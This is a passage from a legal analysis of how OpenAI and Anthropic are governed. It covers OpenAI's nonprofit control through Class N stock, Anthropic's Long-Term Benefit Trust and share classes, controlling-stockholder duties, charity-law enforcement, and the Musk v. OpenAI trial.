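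Most directors would not clearly separate safety from stockholders' profit, and "We can't afford to fall behind" could refer to either. A plaintiff would look for a revenue forecast in the papers the board received before the vote, or for messages about the share price. Such documents would be damaging under OpenAI's clause, but in an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) they would show that the directors had done their job. The clause also gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to keep forecasts out of safety meetings, which may be its most useful everyday effect.

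It is unclear how much stock a plaintiff would need. The 2% threshold applies to suits that enforce the balancing requirement. A stockholder could argue that the mission-only clause is a separate rule, so that one share is enough and the lenient balancing test doesn't protect the directors. But the best argument that the clause is valid is that it is a form of balancing, and a stockholder who relies on that argument gives the court a reason to apply the threshold and the lenient test as well.

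The release would also need the committee's approval. If the PBC went ahead without asking, it would break its contract, and the nonprofit could seek an order to withdraw the model. If the committee approved, members who also sit on the PBC's board might have voted for the release twice, once as company directors and once as committee members responsible for protecting the mission. Stockholders have no say over the committee's vote, which falls under charity law, enforced by the attorneys general.

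## Special shares and trusts that choose the board

OpenAI's mission-only clause defines what directors should value and relies on them to comply. A company can also leave directors' duties unchanged and change who chooses the directors. If the people who elect and dismiss directors have no stake in the company's profits, directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to take the mission seriously, without anyone having to prove a breach of duty in court.

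When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it explained that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. PBC status allows directors to weigh the public's interests, but they still answer only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore set out to create "a different kind of stockholder", with votes but no money at stake. OpenAI reached a similar arrangement because its nonprofit, which already controlled the business, had to keep some of that control when the business became a corporation.

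### OpenAI's Class N stock

OpenAI's nonprofit holds special Class N shares alongside its ordinary stake. Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, as long as the nonprofit holds these shares, its board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can also remove them. Only that board can decide to give up the shares. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, read the certificate as giving the nonprofit a majority of the votes in director elections if it keeps even one Class N share.

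The nonprofit's control of the board therefore doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. Its 26% stake in October 2025 would not have been enough to win a contested board election at an ordinary corporation. New share sales could shrink that stake to 5% without the nonprofit losing any seats.

Other stockholders can't appoint directors, but they can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Sources differ on whether the nonprofit's shares count in that vote. Fried and Reiter exclude them, while Not For Private Gain says the nonprofit's 26% would make a dismissal harder. On the October 2025 shareholdings, and assuming one vote per share, the other stockholders needed Microsoft's support in either case. If the nonprofit's shares are excluded, Microsoft held 27 of the remaining 74 percentage points, more than the third needed to block a dismissal.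 If they are included, the investors and employees other than Microsoft held 47%, short of two-thirds.

The PBC's board had seven members after the restructuring, so the limit allowed two dismissals a year, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements. Fried and Reiter conclude that the right to dismiss directors has "little bite". Not For Private Gain expresses more concern, warning that investors could use it against the directors who care most about the mission. Investors can't install an ally this way, but a director who wants to keep the seat may still act to avoid dismissal.

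#### The same people on both boards

All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter, the SSC's chair, also joined the PBC's board. OpenAI said this would "avoid fragmented governance", as quoted in the Longterm Wiki. It also means that nearly all the people who can fire the PBC's directors are PBC directors themselves.

Not For Private Gain argues that if directors who serve on both boards are loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire becomes "effectively meaningless" and would mainly protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk. The attorneys general require directors on both boards to have yearly training on fiduciary duties. The training may help a director who is unsure which duty applies, but it does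 little to make voting on one's own dismissal less awkward.

The attorneys general also asked for more separation between the two boards. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI had a year from the restructuring, until 28 October 2026, to have at least two nonprofit directors who don't serve on the PBC's board. Christiano joined the nonprofit's board that September, which met the requirement if he stayed off the PBC's board, but it is unclear whether he did. OpenAI had described moving an existing director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, but recruiting a newcomer satisfies Delaware's wording without anyone leaving the PBC's board. If Christiano stayed off that board and nobody else joined or left, seven of the nonprofit's nine directors would still sit on the board of the company they supervise.

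The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the PBC's growth. Besides its 26% stake, it has a warrant (a right to receive more shares) that pays out if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain warns that this could reward speed when caution would be better for the public. The money would go to charitable work rather than to the directors personally, so the temptation is weaker than an ordinary investor's. But Fried and Reiter point out that the directors decide which causes receive the money, and that a larger endowment gives them more influence.

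### Anthropic's five kinds of stock

Anthropic changed its stockholders' voting arrangements when it went public. The summary here is based on the preliminary prospectus of 26 October 2026. Anthropic issued the final prospectus after pricing the shares on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and that version governs wherever the two differ. The offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
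|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | An LLC that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

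(The letters invite confusion. OpenAI's Class N stock gives its holder control of the board, while Anthropic's Class N stock gives its holders almost no vote at all.)

Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power, and because their shares carry no votes, they can't use a shareholder vote to favour their own products. They can still argue for their interests as suppliers. They also keep any right to sue that their holdings give them, because under the PBC statute that right depends on how many shares plaintiffs own, not how many votes they have. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also received Class N stock, about 846.8 million shares or roughly a twentieth of the company, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

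#### The trust's majority

The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number rose to three as the company raised money, and to four when the board grew to seven seats. The trust can now elect them through a single Class T share, after Anthropic merged 1,000 shares into one in September 2026. With one of roughly 18 billion shares, the trust holds far less than the stake required to sue directors over how they balance profit and mission.

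Anthropic's trustees don't sit on the board. This separates them from the directors they supervise, which OpenAI has barely done. It also leaves the trustees further from the business, so they depend on others to tell them what the board is doing.

The trust has at times lacked the board majority it is entitled to elect. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The vacancy left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats, and the certificate gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie.

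An earlier version of the certificate limited the trust's directors even when all four were in office. Under that version, a private agreement with investors could list decisions that needed approval from either the investors' own director or 61% of the board. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board. Fried and Reiter warned that this could leave the trust's majority with little more than the power to block decisions. By October the rule was no longer in the certificate, loops found, although the private agreement may have given the investors' director other powers.

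Outsiders have also found it hard to tell which directors the trust chose. In April 2026, Fried and Reiter counted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, as one of the four directors it had chosen. In October, loops listed her as the common stockholders' choice and inferred by elimination that the trust had elected Chris Liddell. The seats may have changed hands between those dates. If Fried and Reiter were right, one of the directors meant to check management on the trust's behalf was a senior manager.

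#### The founders' share and the employees' votes

The Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. That percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells. As long as the founders agree, Class A holders generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote", in the words of the filing, quoted by Lichtenberg. When no majority of the founders backs either side, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes, so the public in effect decides. The share disappears if the LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

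The founders' economic stakes are small relative to their power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, between 1% and 2% of the company. Before the filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cited a report that Dario Amodei's stake was among the smallest of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and could give away 98% without losing a say over the Class F vote. The less stock they keep, the less they would personally lose if a safety decision hurt the company financially. But the Class F share would carry just as many votes if they lost interest in safety.

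The founders' 50.1% of the vote doesn't apply to the board seats the trust fills, so the founders and the trust share power over the company. Mowshowitz concluded from the full filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The filing's cover describes the employees' Class E votes more narrowly, as covering "certain limited matters".

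If Mowshowitz is right, the employees decide the outcome when the founders and the trustees are in conflict. They know far more about the models than an investment fund does, and some joined because of the mission. But they also own stock, and Fried and Reiter cite an argument that employees paid in equity will care more about profit than about the company's social mission. Employees might also side with founders they know and work for over trustees they have never met.

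Because the founders' LLC controls the general vote, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its usual investor protections, such as the requirement that a majority of directors be independent.

### Who can replace, sue or overrule the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, compare this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* to the way a hospital's board renews itself. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues can decline to reappoint a trustee without proving misconduct.

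Of the first five trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, remained in October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The original trustees included one prominent safety researcher, Christiano. Trustees without technical expertise will rely more heavily on the company's own account of its models, though these biographies don't show how anyone would vote in a crisis.

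The trustees may ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. It must also give the trust advance notice of some major actions. Fried and Reiter put the notice period at five days. According to loops, these actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, which can veto some sales and amendments, the trust can only respond through the directors it chooses.

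Suing the trustees is harder, because the LTBT is a purpose trust. Most trusts manage property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement name someone to enforce it. Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but not the public. An attorney general is also unlikely to step in, as one might for a charity, because the trust's purpose includes the stockholders' financial interests.

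This is a strange choice of enforcers for Decision B, where the board releases a model against safety advice. If the trustees did nothing, the right to sue them would belong to the company that released the model and to investors profiting from it. An investor who cared about safety might sue, but would need to have held enough stock for long enough to qualify.

#### The stockholders' failsafe

Anthropic's trustees and stockholders can amend the trust together. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, trustees and directors could also amend it. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and planned for the required majority to grow as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch", since investors could presumably use it to remove the trustees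 and, through them, the directors they elected.

Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to say how large the supermajority must be. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an older certificate, which required both a stockholder threshold and 75% of the board to change the provisions on the trust's shares. The later certificate that loops read gave stockholders no way to override the trust. Even converting the trust's Class T stock to ordinary shares required the trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October 2026.

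Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026 before Anthropic announced the Class F share, expected a public offering to weaken the founders' ability to block investors from using the failsafe. The share's effect depends on which votes the supermajority counts. If it counts general votes, the share strengthens that ability, because public investors can never have more than 49.9% of the votes and would need the founders' support. If it counts only shares with economic rights, the founders hold roughly a tenth, and investors could probably act without them.

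The trust agreement was one of several private documents that mattered. The trust also appears to be a party to a voting agreement that might restrict whom it can elect. The investors' rights agreement might give investors a say over particular decisions. Anthropic asked the public to trust the trustees, and loops thought the company should publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement immediately, although the public offering might lead to their release anyway.

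### Self-appointed people and investors' money

The main academic argument against these arrangements is that investors supply the money while people they did not choose decide how much profit to give up. These people, whom Fried and Reiter call "guardians", also choose their own successors.

An ordinary board can tie an executive's pay to the share price. No comparable measure exists for the benefit of humanity, so a company can't design a bonus that rewards guardians for pursuing it well. Critics usually conclude that guardians will do too little, because the company needs money and guardians have no reason to resist its funders. Fried and Reiter agree that this is a risk but add that guardians may do too much. Without investors or incentives to restrain them, guardians may hurt the investors and set back their own mission. Fried and Reiter name this danger after Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream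 maker whose independent directors fought its owner, Unilever.

OpenAI and Anthropic combine outside investors with a mission that may require turning profit away. Some businesses that foundations or trusts control don't have this potential conflict. The trust behind Hershey, the chocolate maker, supports a school with the company's profits, so its interests roughly match those of other investors. Patagonia's purpose trust pursues environmental aims, but the clothing company has no outside investors who could object.

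#### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Fried and Reiter's AI evidence comes from the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The board announced on 17 November that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, learned of the dismissal only moments before the announcement. When OpenAI's strategy chief protested that directors couldn't have a duty to let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. The board gave in on 22 November, and all but one of its remaining members agreed to step down.

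Fried and Reiter argue that the directors nearly wiped out the investors and made the company less cautious, since several of the people most concerned with safety later left. They concede that the directors may have had other reasons for dismissing Altman. The episode fits the opposite criticism, that the board had too little power, at least as well. The board had complete legal control of the company, but its decision did not last a week because the staff could walk out and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

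Fried and Reiter found only three companies of this kind, and only two had suffered a public breakdown. (Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes, so he is not a complete outsider.) Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, and they doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat the events of 2023 soon. They worry about successors whom nobody can predict, and they think a kill switch like Anthropic's lowers the risk.

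#### Notice and price

Investors in these companies knew the risk, since OpenAI's old investment terms and Anthropic's prospectus both included warnings. Someone who expects guardians to waste profits can offer less for the shares or buy something else. If the share price reflects the risk correctly, founders and earlier investors bear the loss by selling for less, and later buyers pay a fair price.

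Anthropic's offering at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion suggests that buyers did not demand a very large discount, although nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without the trust. Investors are also used to having little say. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4.

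Those figures are weak evidence about trusts, however. The founders of a typical company with two classes of stock own much of the stock and lose money when the price falls, while Anthropic's trustees own none of the company's stock. Strong companies can also insist on terms that weaker ones can't, so the high returns may be due to the quality of the business rather than the voting rules.

A lower share price also protects investors only against risks they can foresee. A buyer can judge today's trustees but not the people those trustees will choose in ten years, and would struggle to value a kill switch without knowing what majority it requires. More importantly, the lower price compensates only investors. If guardians damage the mission they are supposed to protect, the people who would have benefited from it are not compensated. Notice and price are a reply to the complaint that guardians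 treat investors unfairly, but they are not evidence that guardians do their job well.

### What a controlling stockholder owes the others

An ordinary stockholder may vote selfishly, but one who controls the company has fiduciary duties to the others, because control makes it easy to take value from them. Control doesn't depend only on the percentage of shares owned. In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court treated Alcatel, a telecommunications company that owned 43.3% of Lynch's shares, as Lynch's controller because it dominated the board in practice. Alcatel therefore had to meet the demanding standard of entire fairness when it bought out the other stockholders.

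Delaware added a definition of "controlling stockholder" to its corporation law in March 2025, through a reform known as SB 21. The term now includes anyone with a majority of the votes in general elections of directors, or with the right to choose a majority of the board. Someone with at least a third of the votes can also qualify if they have equivalent power in practice and a role in management. OpenAI's nonprofit easily fits the definition. Anthropic seems to have two controlling stockholders, since the founders' LLC has 50.1% of the general vote and the trust chooses most of the directors.

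SB 21 also made deals with controllers easier to defend. In 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court had held in *Match Group* that a controller needed the approval of both an independent committee and the other stockholders to escape the entire fairness test. Under SB 21, either is enough if the process is sound, except when the deal takes a public company private.

These rules cover deals between the company and its controller, and decisions that give the controller a benefit the other stockholders don't share. They would matter if the founders sold Anthropic a business they owned, or if OpenAI's nonprofit used its power over the board to get valuable technology for itself. A trust gets no such benefit from electing cautious directors. An investor might argue that safety is a private benefit to an organization that exists to promote it, but the company has also publicly promised to pursue safety.

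*In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores* (2024) is closer to what a mission-driven controller might do. A committee of the retailer's directors planned to liquidate part of the business. Edward Lampert, the controlling stockholder, thought this would destroy value, so he removed two directors and changed the bylaws to obstruct the plan. Vice Chancellor Laster, who had also decided the *Moelis* case, held that a controller who votes to change a company's course must not harm it or its minority stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. Lampert met that standard, because he had acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for his belief. (He lost on a separate claim that he later bought out the minority too cheaply.)

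Lampert believed he was saving the stockholders money, but a trust that dismisses directors to stop a $10 billion release knows that stockholders will probably lose money. That looks like knowing harm to the minority. The trust's best answer would be that these stockholders bought shares in a PBC, so they are entitled to have their returns weighed against other interests, and they aren't wronged if that weighing favours safety.

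That answer would probably succeed, but a court would have to extend the statute slightly by analogy. Section 365(b) protects *directors* who make an informed and disinterested decision, but it doesn't mention a stockholder that replaces them. SB 21 helps by freeing controllers from damages for mere carelessness, though they remain liable for disloyalty and bad faith. An investor would struggle to prove either against trustees who gained nothing, unless they had used the mission as an excuse for a private grudge.

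OpenAI's nonprofit is in a stronger position on safety than Anthropic's trust. Fried and Reiter think the nonprofit may owe investors duties when it blocks the PBC's actions, but they doubt those duties would restrain it much. The certificate already requires the PBC's directors to ignore profit on safety issues, so a nonprofit that does the same is following the company's own definition of its interests. On other subjects, the nonprofit would have to rely on the ordinary PBC balance, as Anthropic's trust would.

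### Withholding the $10 billion model

Special shares have little effect on whether investors win a lawsuit in Decision A, but they make it much harder for investors to replace the board that withheld the model. At an ordinary company, a majority of shareholders unhappy with the decision could elect new directors and have the model on sale within months.

Based on the 2025 shareholdings, OpenAI's other stockholders would need Microsoft's support to remove two of the PBC's seven directors. The nonprofit would then fill both seats, perhaps with people even more cautious than those removed. The stockholders could not remove more directors until the twelve months had passed, and by then a competitor might have released something better and made the dispute pointless.

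Anthropic's public investors couldn't outvote the founders or remove the trust's directors. They could try to use the failsafe if they had enough votes. Fried and Reiter think investors would rarely use it against guardians who were protecting humanity from a real danger, partly for fear of public criticism. The $10 billion in revenue at stake is also less than 1% of Anthropic's market valuation in November 2026, so a large investor might well prefer the delay to a public fight over control.

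The founders would be more dangerous opponents. If they wanted to release the model and the trust's four directors did not, then on Mowshowitz's reading the founders could appeal to the employees and overrule the trust. A cautious board's protection would then depend on what several thousand employees with stock in the company thought of the risk.

### Releasing a model against safety advice

In Decision B, the body that chooses the board has to act, and it can only do so slowly. Anthropic's trustees would first have to learn of the safety staff's recommendation. Their right to information helps only if they know what to ask for, and a product launch isn't clearly among the events that require advance notice. They would then have to agree among themselves, dismiss the directors who had voted for release and find others willing to serve. Even then, the new directors could lawfully decide to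 leave the model on sale.

The threat of dismissal may work better than dismissal itself. Directors who know that the trustees will ask about every serious safety warning have a reason to deal with each one before the vote. This depends on the trustees asking, and on the directors believing that the trustees would act. The trust left a seat empty for months in 2026, which doesn't help convince directors that it would act.

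OpenAI's nonprofit could act faster, because it needs only a board vote to dismiss a PBC director. But in Decision B, most of the nonprofit's directors would already have approved the release as PBC directors. Kolter and any other director who served only on the nonprofit's board could object, but would lose if the rest voted together. They would have a better chance in the SSC, which can halt a release without dismissing anyone. If the SSC also approved the release, no stockholder could force the nonprofit to use its Class N stock.

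## Charity law: who can hold a nonprofit parent to its purpose

OpenAI's nonprofit can dismiss the directors of its for-profit company and, through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), halt a release. No stockholder can make it use these powers, but a public official might be able to, because charity law requires the nonprofit's directors to pursue a stated purpose and lets the official take them to court if they don't. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so charity law doesn't apply to it in this way.

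The law ties a charity's property to the purpose in its founding document. The stockholders of an ordinary company can agree to change its business, sell it or close it, since the gains and losses are theirs, but a charity has no owners who could give that consent.

### Property tied to a purpose

*Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeal court decision, shows how strictly a court can hold a nonprofit to its purpose. A nonprofit corporation had run a hospital in Los Angeles since the 1920s. In 1971 it leased the hospital to an outside company for 25 years and planned to spend the rent on free clinics for the poor. Evelle Younger, the state's attorney general, objected, and the court agreed with him because the corporation's founding articles and its history committed it to running a hospital. It could open clinics as well, but it couldn't give up the hospital to pay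 for them. It didn't matter that nobody doubted the clinics were charitable, or that they might have done more good than the hospital.

OpenAI's December 2024 plan looked a lot like the Los Angeles lease. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's control and left it making grants. A fair price for that control would not have solved the problem, just as a fair rent did not solve it in Los Angeles.

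OpenAI would have had a decent answer. The hospital's articles named an activity, but the nonprofit's certificate mainly names an outcome, that AGI benefits all of humanity. A charity could pursue that outcome without controlling a laboratory, for example by paying for safety research. But grants to schools are harder to fit under that purpose, and controlling a leading AI developer is an unusually direct way to influence how AGI turns out. No court had to choose between these readings, because OpenAI dropped the plan.

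### What a charity's directors owe

Delaware law governs the duties of the nonprofit's directors. The leading case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which concerned a family foundation's stock dealings with the relatives who ran it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. But it judged the insiders' dealings by corporate rules, which allow such dealings if they are fair, rather than the stricter rules for trustees. It also refused to second-guess charity directors' decisions that look valid on their face, and compared this restraint to the business judgment rule.

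Delaware law therefore holds a charity's directors strictly to its purpose but gives them latitude in how they pursue it. OpenAI's nonprofit directors may not make enriching Microsoft their goal, but if they honestly believe that releasing a risky model early will help humanity, a judge will hesitate to overrule them. The memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) restates this two-part duty by requiring directors to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission" and with the loyalty and care that Delaware law requires.

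Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the for-profit's board, where they owe duties to a company with investors. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), two directors who served on the boards of both a parent company and its subsidiary had used the subsidiary's information to study, for the parent's benefit, what price the parent could afford to pay for the rest of the subsidiary's shares. The Delaware Supreme Court held that serving on two boards doesn't dilute a director's duty to either company. An OpenAI director therefore can't excuse a decision made for the nonprofit by pointing to the investors' interests.

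### Who may bring the case

The attorney general is the usual plaintiff, because a charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to enforce its purpose themselves. Many courts also let people sue a charity if they have a special interest in it, as the residents of a particular care home might. OpenAI's intended beneficiaries are all of humanity, so no one has a more special interest as a beneficiary than anyone else.

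In California, a charity's trustees can sue to hold it to its purpose, as the attorney general can. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let three trustees of a charitable college sue to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. The court reasoned that an attorney general supervises many charities and may never hear of a problem, while trustees see it from the inside and are too few to burden the charity with excessive lawsuits.

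Under *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), a board can't avoid *Holt* by voting out a director who has sued. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation in San Diego, sued her fellow directors over a multimillion-dollar settlement with the founder's disinherited son. The board didn't re-elect her at the next annual election. The lower courts dismissed her claims because she was no longer a director, but the California Supreme Court reversed.

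Under these authorities, Kolter, who chairs the SSC, or Christiano could sue the other directors for abandoning the mission, and could continue the suit even after losing a board seat. But *Turner* interpreted statutes written for California nonprofits, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so a court might apply Delaware's rule on who may sue.

Delaware makes it harder for directors to sue. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), its Supreme Court refused to let a director who owned no stock sue on a company's behalf, partly because the stockholders could do so themselves. OpenAI's nonprofit has no stockholders, but its 2017 bylaws make the directors its members, and Delaware treats members of a nonstock corporation much like stockholders. If the bylaws still have that rule, a dissenting director could probably sue as a member. But a director who lost the board seat would also lose the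 membership, and the suit might fail as a result.

In California, members of the public can also ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as relators. The attorney general can refuse, so this option helps most when the office agrees with the complaint but would prefer that someone else litigate it.

Donors ordinarily give up control of a gift when they make it, but a donor who attached conditions may be able to enforce them. In a 2005 case, a California appeals court let a foundation enforce the terms of a $1 million gift for a professor's chair at UCLA. Elon Musk needed to argue that his donations also came with conditions he could enforce.

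### The duty stops at the nonprofit's board

None of these plaintiffs could sue an investor for failing to serve humanity, because that duty belongs to the nonprofit and its directors. It affects Microsoft and other investors in OpenAI Group PBC only because the nonprofit appoints the company's board and can veto some of the company's actions.

Delaware had an earlier charity with a similar structure. In 1953 the industrialist Howard Hughes founded a medical research institute, gave it his aircraft company and made himself its only trustee. He died in 1976 without naming a successor. Delaware's attorney general went to court, and in 1984 the Court of Chancery appointed eight new trustees, who sold the aircraft company to General Motors the next year for about $5 billion. The court decided who would run the charity, but it didn't order Hughes Aircraft to run its business for the benefit of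 medicine, and the company's customers and employees never had a duty to advance medicine.

Charity law applies directly to outsiders only when they take part in someone else's breach. A person who knowingly helps directors breach a charitable trust can be liable, and so can one who receives the charity's property knowing the directors had no right to hand it over. Because liability depends on what the outsider knew, an investor who put money into OpenAI after October 2025 can point out that two attorneys general had studied the new structure for a year and allowed it.

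### Musk v. OpenAI

*Musk v. Altman*, filed in federal court in California on 5 August 2024, is the most direct attempt so far to enforce OpenAI's founding promise. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. By the time he sued, he had left after a dispute with his co-founders and started a rival laboratory, xAI.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. He argued that he had given the money to a nonprofit that would develop AI safely for everyone, and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of his co-founders, had turned it into a business worth $800 billion. The unjust enrichment claim rested on the same facts but concerned what the defendants had gained. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach with its $10 billion investment in 2023.

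Musk didn't have a formal gift agreement, which was the weakest part of his case. A donation to a charity doesn't by itself create a separate trust that the donor can enforce, so he had to use emails, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and what the founders had told each other to show that one existed.

#### The ruling of March 2025

Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction to block OpenAI's conversion until the trial. Courts grant one only if the plaintiff will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. She refused on 4 March 2025 because it was debatable whether his gifts had created a trust. But she indicated that, if they had, using charitable money to build a for-profit company would be a serious and irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial on the central claims.

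OpenAI could go on planning, but it now faced a judge who took the charitable trust theory seriously. In a motion to dismiss and a motion for summary judgment, it asked her to throw the case out because Musk had sued too late, and she refused both times. As the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains, the two sides disputed the facts that determined when the limitations period began, and she left those facts to the jury.

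#### The trial

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. He also confronted Brockman with a journal from OpenAI's early days, in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had wanted control for himself, had tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla, and had stopped paying when they refused.

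The nine jurors got no further than the first question on the verdict form, which was about time. The limit for breach of charitable trust is three years, so Musk's claim was too late if he had known, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said had removed the caps on profit. (OpenAI formally abolished the caps only in October 2025.)

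On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had brought his claims against OpenAI and his claim against Microsoft too late. Judges traditionally decide breach of trust claims, so the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers said she would accept it. When the verdict came, she had just begun hearing evidence on remedies from Musk's expert, who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

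#### What nobody decided

William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". The verdict supports this only on timing, as the jurors evidently didn't believe Musk's account of when he learned what was happening. They made no finding on whether his gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped.

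Molo said Musk would appeal. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit would hear the case, and Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before the court considered the other issues. Appeals judges rarely overturn a factual finding supported by evidence, so he would do better to argue that the jury applied the wrong legal test for when the three years began.

The three-year time limit makes it hard for a donor to decide when to sue a charity that changes gradually. In 2019, a suit claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its mission would have looked premature, because OpenAI had capped its investors' returns and kept the nonprofit in charge. By the time the claim looked strong, the three years had run out, and the jury decided that Musk had sued too late.

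California law gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, much longer than Musk had. The finding against him therefore doesn't prevent the state from suing over the same events.

### How the attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control

Both attorneys general began asking questions well before OpenAI settled on a structure. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. Rob Bonta of California has authority over out-of-state charities that operate or hold assets in California. In January 2025, The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported that he had asked OpenAI how it would move assets out of its nonprofit. His later *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described an investigation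 lasting a year and a half, which would put its start in the spring of 2024.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice says that this followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and OpenAI's own announcement also mentioned its discussions with their offices. OpenAI was also under pressure from Gonzalez Rogers's ruling two months earlier and from former employees campaigning against the plan. But only Jennings and Bonta could have sued over the whole plan without first proving that they had a right to be in court.

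The reversal is the best evidence that charity law can change what an AI company does. In May 2025, OpenAI gave up a structure that it had said its investors wanted, while two attorneys general with power over its nonprofit were examining the plan. No one could have made the same demand of Google. In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all of them end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal form. That is too strong for the reversal, but it fits the rest of the settlement better, since the attorneys general let OpenAI drop the profit caps and put the mission first only on safety.

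### What legal force the 2025 undertakings have

Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection for Delaware, conditional on a list of commitments. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding for California, which has more explicit enforcement terms than the Delaware statement.

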